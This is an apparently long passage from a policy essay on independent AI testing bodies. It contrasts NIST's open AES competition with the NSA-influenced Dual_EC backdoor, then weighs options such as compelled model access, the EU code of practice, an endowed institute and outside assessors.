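CAISSI's parent agency, NIST, has faced secret government influence before. Its encryption standards protect bank payments, medical records and government files around the world, and most users cannot check the mathematics themselves. Two of those standards, developed less than ten years apart, had opposite effects on NIST's reputation.

By the mid-1990s the American encryption standard, DES, was becoming insecure. Its 56-bit keys allowed about 72 quadrillion possibilities, and computers were getting fast enough to try them all. Many cryptographers had also distrusted DES for nearly two decades, partly because they could not see why its designers had made certain choices. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, had advised on the design in the 1970s and kept some of the reasons for it secret. Researchers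 later found that the unexplained changes had made DES stronger against one type of attack, although its key was still short.

NIST chose the replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), through an open competition. It announced the plan in January 1997, asked the public to comment on the rules, and invited designs from anyone in the world. Entrants had to publish their designs in full and agree to charge no royalties if they won. In 1998 NIST accepted 15 candidates from teams in a dozen countries.

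The teams then tried to break one another's designs. Cryptographers found a weakness in Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, during the conference at which its designers presented it. NIST cut the field to five in 1999 and published a report explaining its reasons. At the last conference, in April 2000, it asked participants for their views. Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, received 86 positive responses and 10 negative ones, the best balance of any finalist. NIST chose Rijndael that October and issued the standard in November 2001.

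An American agency had picked a foreign design over finalists from IBM and other American teams. The NSA also reviewed the finalists, and in 2003 it approved AES to protect secret government information. The NSA's involvement did little harm to trust in AES because it had not supplied any unexplained part of the design.

### How Dual_EC damaged it

In 2006 NIST published four methods for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. One of them, Dual_EC, came from the NSA. An attacker who can predict the numbers a computer generates can often work out its secret keys, however strong the encryption.

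Dual_EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number s. It outputs most of the digits of the horizontal coordinate of sQ, then uses the horizontal coordinate of sP as its next secret number.

This is safe only if nobody knows how P and Q are related. Suppose whoever chose them kept a number d for which P = dQ. An eavesdropper who knows d can recover sQ from the output, after guessing the 16 missing bits in at most 65,536 tries, and multiply it by d:

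d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

That gives the generator's next secret number, and with it every later output. Anyone without d sees numbers that look close to random.

The standard did not explain where Q came from. In 2004 a NIST cryptographer had asked a colleague on the drafting committee about its origin, according to emails that NIST later released. The colleague replied that the NSA had rejected a more transparent way of choosing Q, and that he was not allowed to discuss the idea publicly. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly how such a back door would work. NIST kept Dual_EC in the standard for six more years.

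In September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. The New York Times identified Dual_EC as one of them. Within days NIST told people to stop using Dual_EC, and in April 2014 it removed it from the draft revision of the standard. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product.

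The NSA has never publicly admitted that it kept d, so the back door remains an inference, though a strong one. The design was dangerous whether or not the NSA kept d. In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that somebody had replaced Juniper's Q with another point. An attacker who knew the matching d could have read traffic that customers thought was private.

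| | AES | Dual_EC |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the design | 15 competing teams | The NSA |
| Reasons for its fixed values | Published by the designers | Unexplained |
| People with a strong reason to find flaws | Rival teams | A few curious outsiders |
| Response to known weaknesses | NIST eliminated weak candidates | NIST kept it for six years |
| Role of the NSA | One reviewer among many | Author and adviser |

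NIST asked for public comments on both, so a comment period alone is a weak safeguard. Comments help when people have enough information and motivation to find faults, and when the hub can act on what they find. The law required NIST to consult the NSA, but not to defer to it. An outside panel that reviewed the affair in 2014 told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

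Government buyers made the damage worse. A product that used Dual_EC and needed federal certification had to use the points P and Q specified in the standard. The government purchasing that helps a hub spread good practice can therefore spread bad practice too.

An AI hub cannot copy the whole AES procedure, which took nearly five years. But it can adopt the quicker parts, such as publishing the reason for each recommendation, naming the organisation that proposed it, and paying outsiders to try to defeat a draft test. NIST returned to open competition for encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers, and published the first standards in 2024.

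### A legal right to test

Four remedies have serious backing, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | Secures access to models? | Protects the money? | Protects publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A British regulator with power to compel access | Yes, within the limits of British law | No | Only if the law says so |
| The EU's code of practice, with the AI Act behind it | Yes, for models on the EU market | No | Partly |
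| An endowed independent institute | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside assessors within the American system | Only for models that companies submit | Partly | No |

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wants a regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when they cause harm. The institute's July report, summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), praises AISI's technical skill but finds a gap between discovering a risk and preventing it. The amendments to a cybersecurity bill that Narayan announced in October would deal with reporting and reviewing serious incidents, a much smaller step than compelling access.

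The main objection is that companies will become less candid. At present an engineer can tell AISI about an embarrassing flaw without expecting a fine. If telling AISI could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers may advise engineers to answer only the questions they are asked.

Suppose four of five developers cooperate voluntarily and each tells the institute about 20 problems, for a total of 80. If a law brought in the fifth but made all five more guarded, the institute would hear about more problems only if each developer still reported more than 16, a drop of less than a fifth. The law might still be worthwhile if reporting fell further, because the developer that refuses to cooperate could well be the least careful.

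Aviation offers a good reply to the objection. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator agrees not to use the reports against them, except in cases of crimes and accidents, and can reduce the penalty for an honest mistake reported promptly. Britain could likewise keep AISI as the tester and give a separate regulator the power to punish. AISI would pass on to the regulator only findings above a published level of danger. Companies would still be guarded about the worst flaws, but a law could make hiding those an offence.

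Jurisdiction is the harder problem. Parliament can forbid a company to sell an untested model in Britain, but it cannot make an American company defy American export controls. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) proposes that Britain join countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea in developing their own advanced AI. That would give Britain models it could always test, but it would be slow and expensive. AISI would also still need access to American models, because the British public would keep using them.

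### Europe's code with a law behind it

The EU already has much of what the Ada Lovelace Institute wants. For example, Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025 but still has to show that it complies with the AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

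Under the code's safety and security chapter, developers of the most powerful models should report how they have assessed and reduced serious risks. They should also bring in independent evaluators, unless they cannot find qualified ones. A signatory should send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian government of its agent's intrusion.

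This system removes the need to ask for a favour, but a company can avoid it by releasing a model late in Europe or not at all. The EU would then have little power over a dangerous model that the company was using internally in California. Europe is too large a market for most developers to give up permanently, so this objection is much weaker for commercial products, but it still applies to models that companies never sell.

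The AI Office also depends on politicians. It is part of the Commission, which wants European AI companies to succeed and negotiates trade with the United States. The EU has put off some of the Act's other deadlines and dropped a proposed AI liability law. Officials may leave a legal power unused, but the public can see it in the statute and ask why, which nobody could have done with a private agreement between Anthropic and AISI.

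### Money that nobody can withdraw

*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) proposes an independent institute with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of $12 million a year. Wallsten is president of the Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank. The institute would need an endowment of $300 million and would spend 4% of it a year. Donors would give the money irrevocably, so neither they nor a government could withdraw it after an unwelcome finding. The sum is realistic, since Meta put $280 million into an irrevocable trust for the board that reviews its decisions on what users may post.

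Wallsten argues from the failures of other bodies. Governments can rename or redirect their institutes. Universities can close a centre that doesn't fit their structure, as Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. Bodies that companies pay for tend to produce statements everyone can accept. Wallsten overstates the point about governments by treating the new name and narrower scope of Britain's institute, AISI, as similar to what happened to the American one. AISI has since received more money and continued to publish.

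The institute would not need access to private models. It would assess whether companies' safety frameworks restrain them, model how developers compete, and establish the facts after an incident. Wallsten compares this work to that of RAND, which developed much of the theory of nuclear deterrence without building any bombs.

One objection is that such an institute could not discover the flaws that AISI found in OpenAI's safeguards, because an endowment protects a hub's freedom to speak but does not give it access to confidential information. Wallsten replies that testing models and studying institutions are separate jobs and that existing bodies already do the first. That is fair, but it means the proposed institute would supplement a testing hub, not replace one.

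An endowed institute may also have too little reason to listen to anybody. Wallsten admits that RAND had enormous influence without democratic oversight and made disastrous mistakes about Vietnam. He wants people with no stake in an endowed institute's survival to review it, and says its founders should revise or abandon the design if the institute has not informed any decisions after five years. Donors would need to write that condition into the trust at the start, because an irrevocable gift leaves them little power to enforce it later.

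### Outside assessors for American tests

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends keeping the White House's voluntary system but adding an independent check. Under the June order, the director of the NSA helps set the secret standard for which models are powerful enough to need review and makes the final decision about each model, so nobody outside could notice if the standard were wrong.

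Mingyan Liu suggests having federally funded research and development centres assess developers' models. These are non-profit or university-run laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. The contracts restrict outside work, so the laboratories do not rely on money from those developers. One candidate is Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC. Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to new models.

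An extra assessor adds expense and delay. Liu replies that the laboratories already have secure buildings, qualified staff and Defense Department contracts. This answers most of the objection, but the plan has a weakness, because a laboratory that relies on the Defense Department is independent of OpenAI but not of the government, and the security agencies would keep the final decision. NIST was in a similar position with Dual_EC, when its capable cryptographers asked the right question but accepted a poor answer.

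Congress could better protect the American centre by writing its duties into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would do this and authorise up to $20 million for the centre, according to Transformer. A president could still choose a compliant director, but officials would find it harder to end the centre's work quietly. The bill would be more useful if it also required the centre to publish a summary of every model assessment within a fixed time, with a classified annex for dangerous details.

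A hub could reveal some of its dependence on companies and governments without a new law by publishing a quarterly list of major model releases. The list would show which models the hub tested before release, how long it had to test them and whether anyone restricted what it could report. The public learned that AISI had not had access to Mythos 5.1 partly because its director answered a member of parliament's questions. A regular list would reveal the next refusal sooner and give companies and governments a reason to reconsider withholding access or restricting reports.
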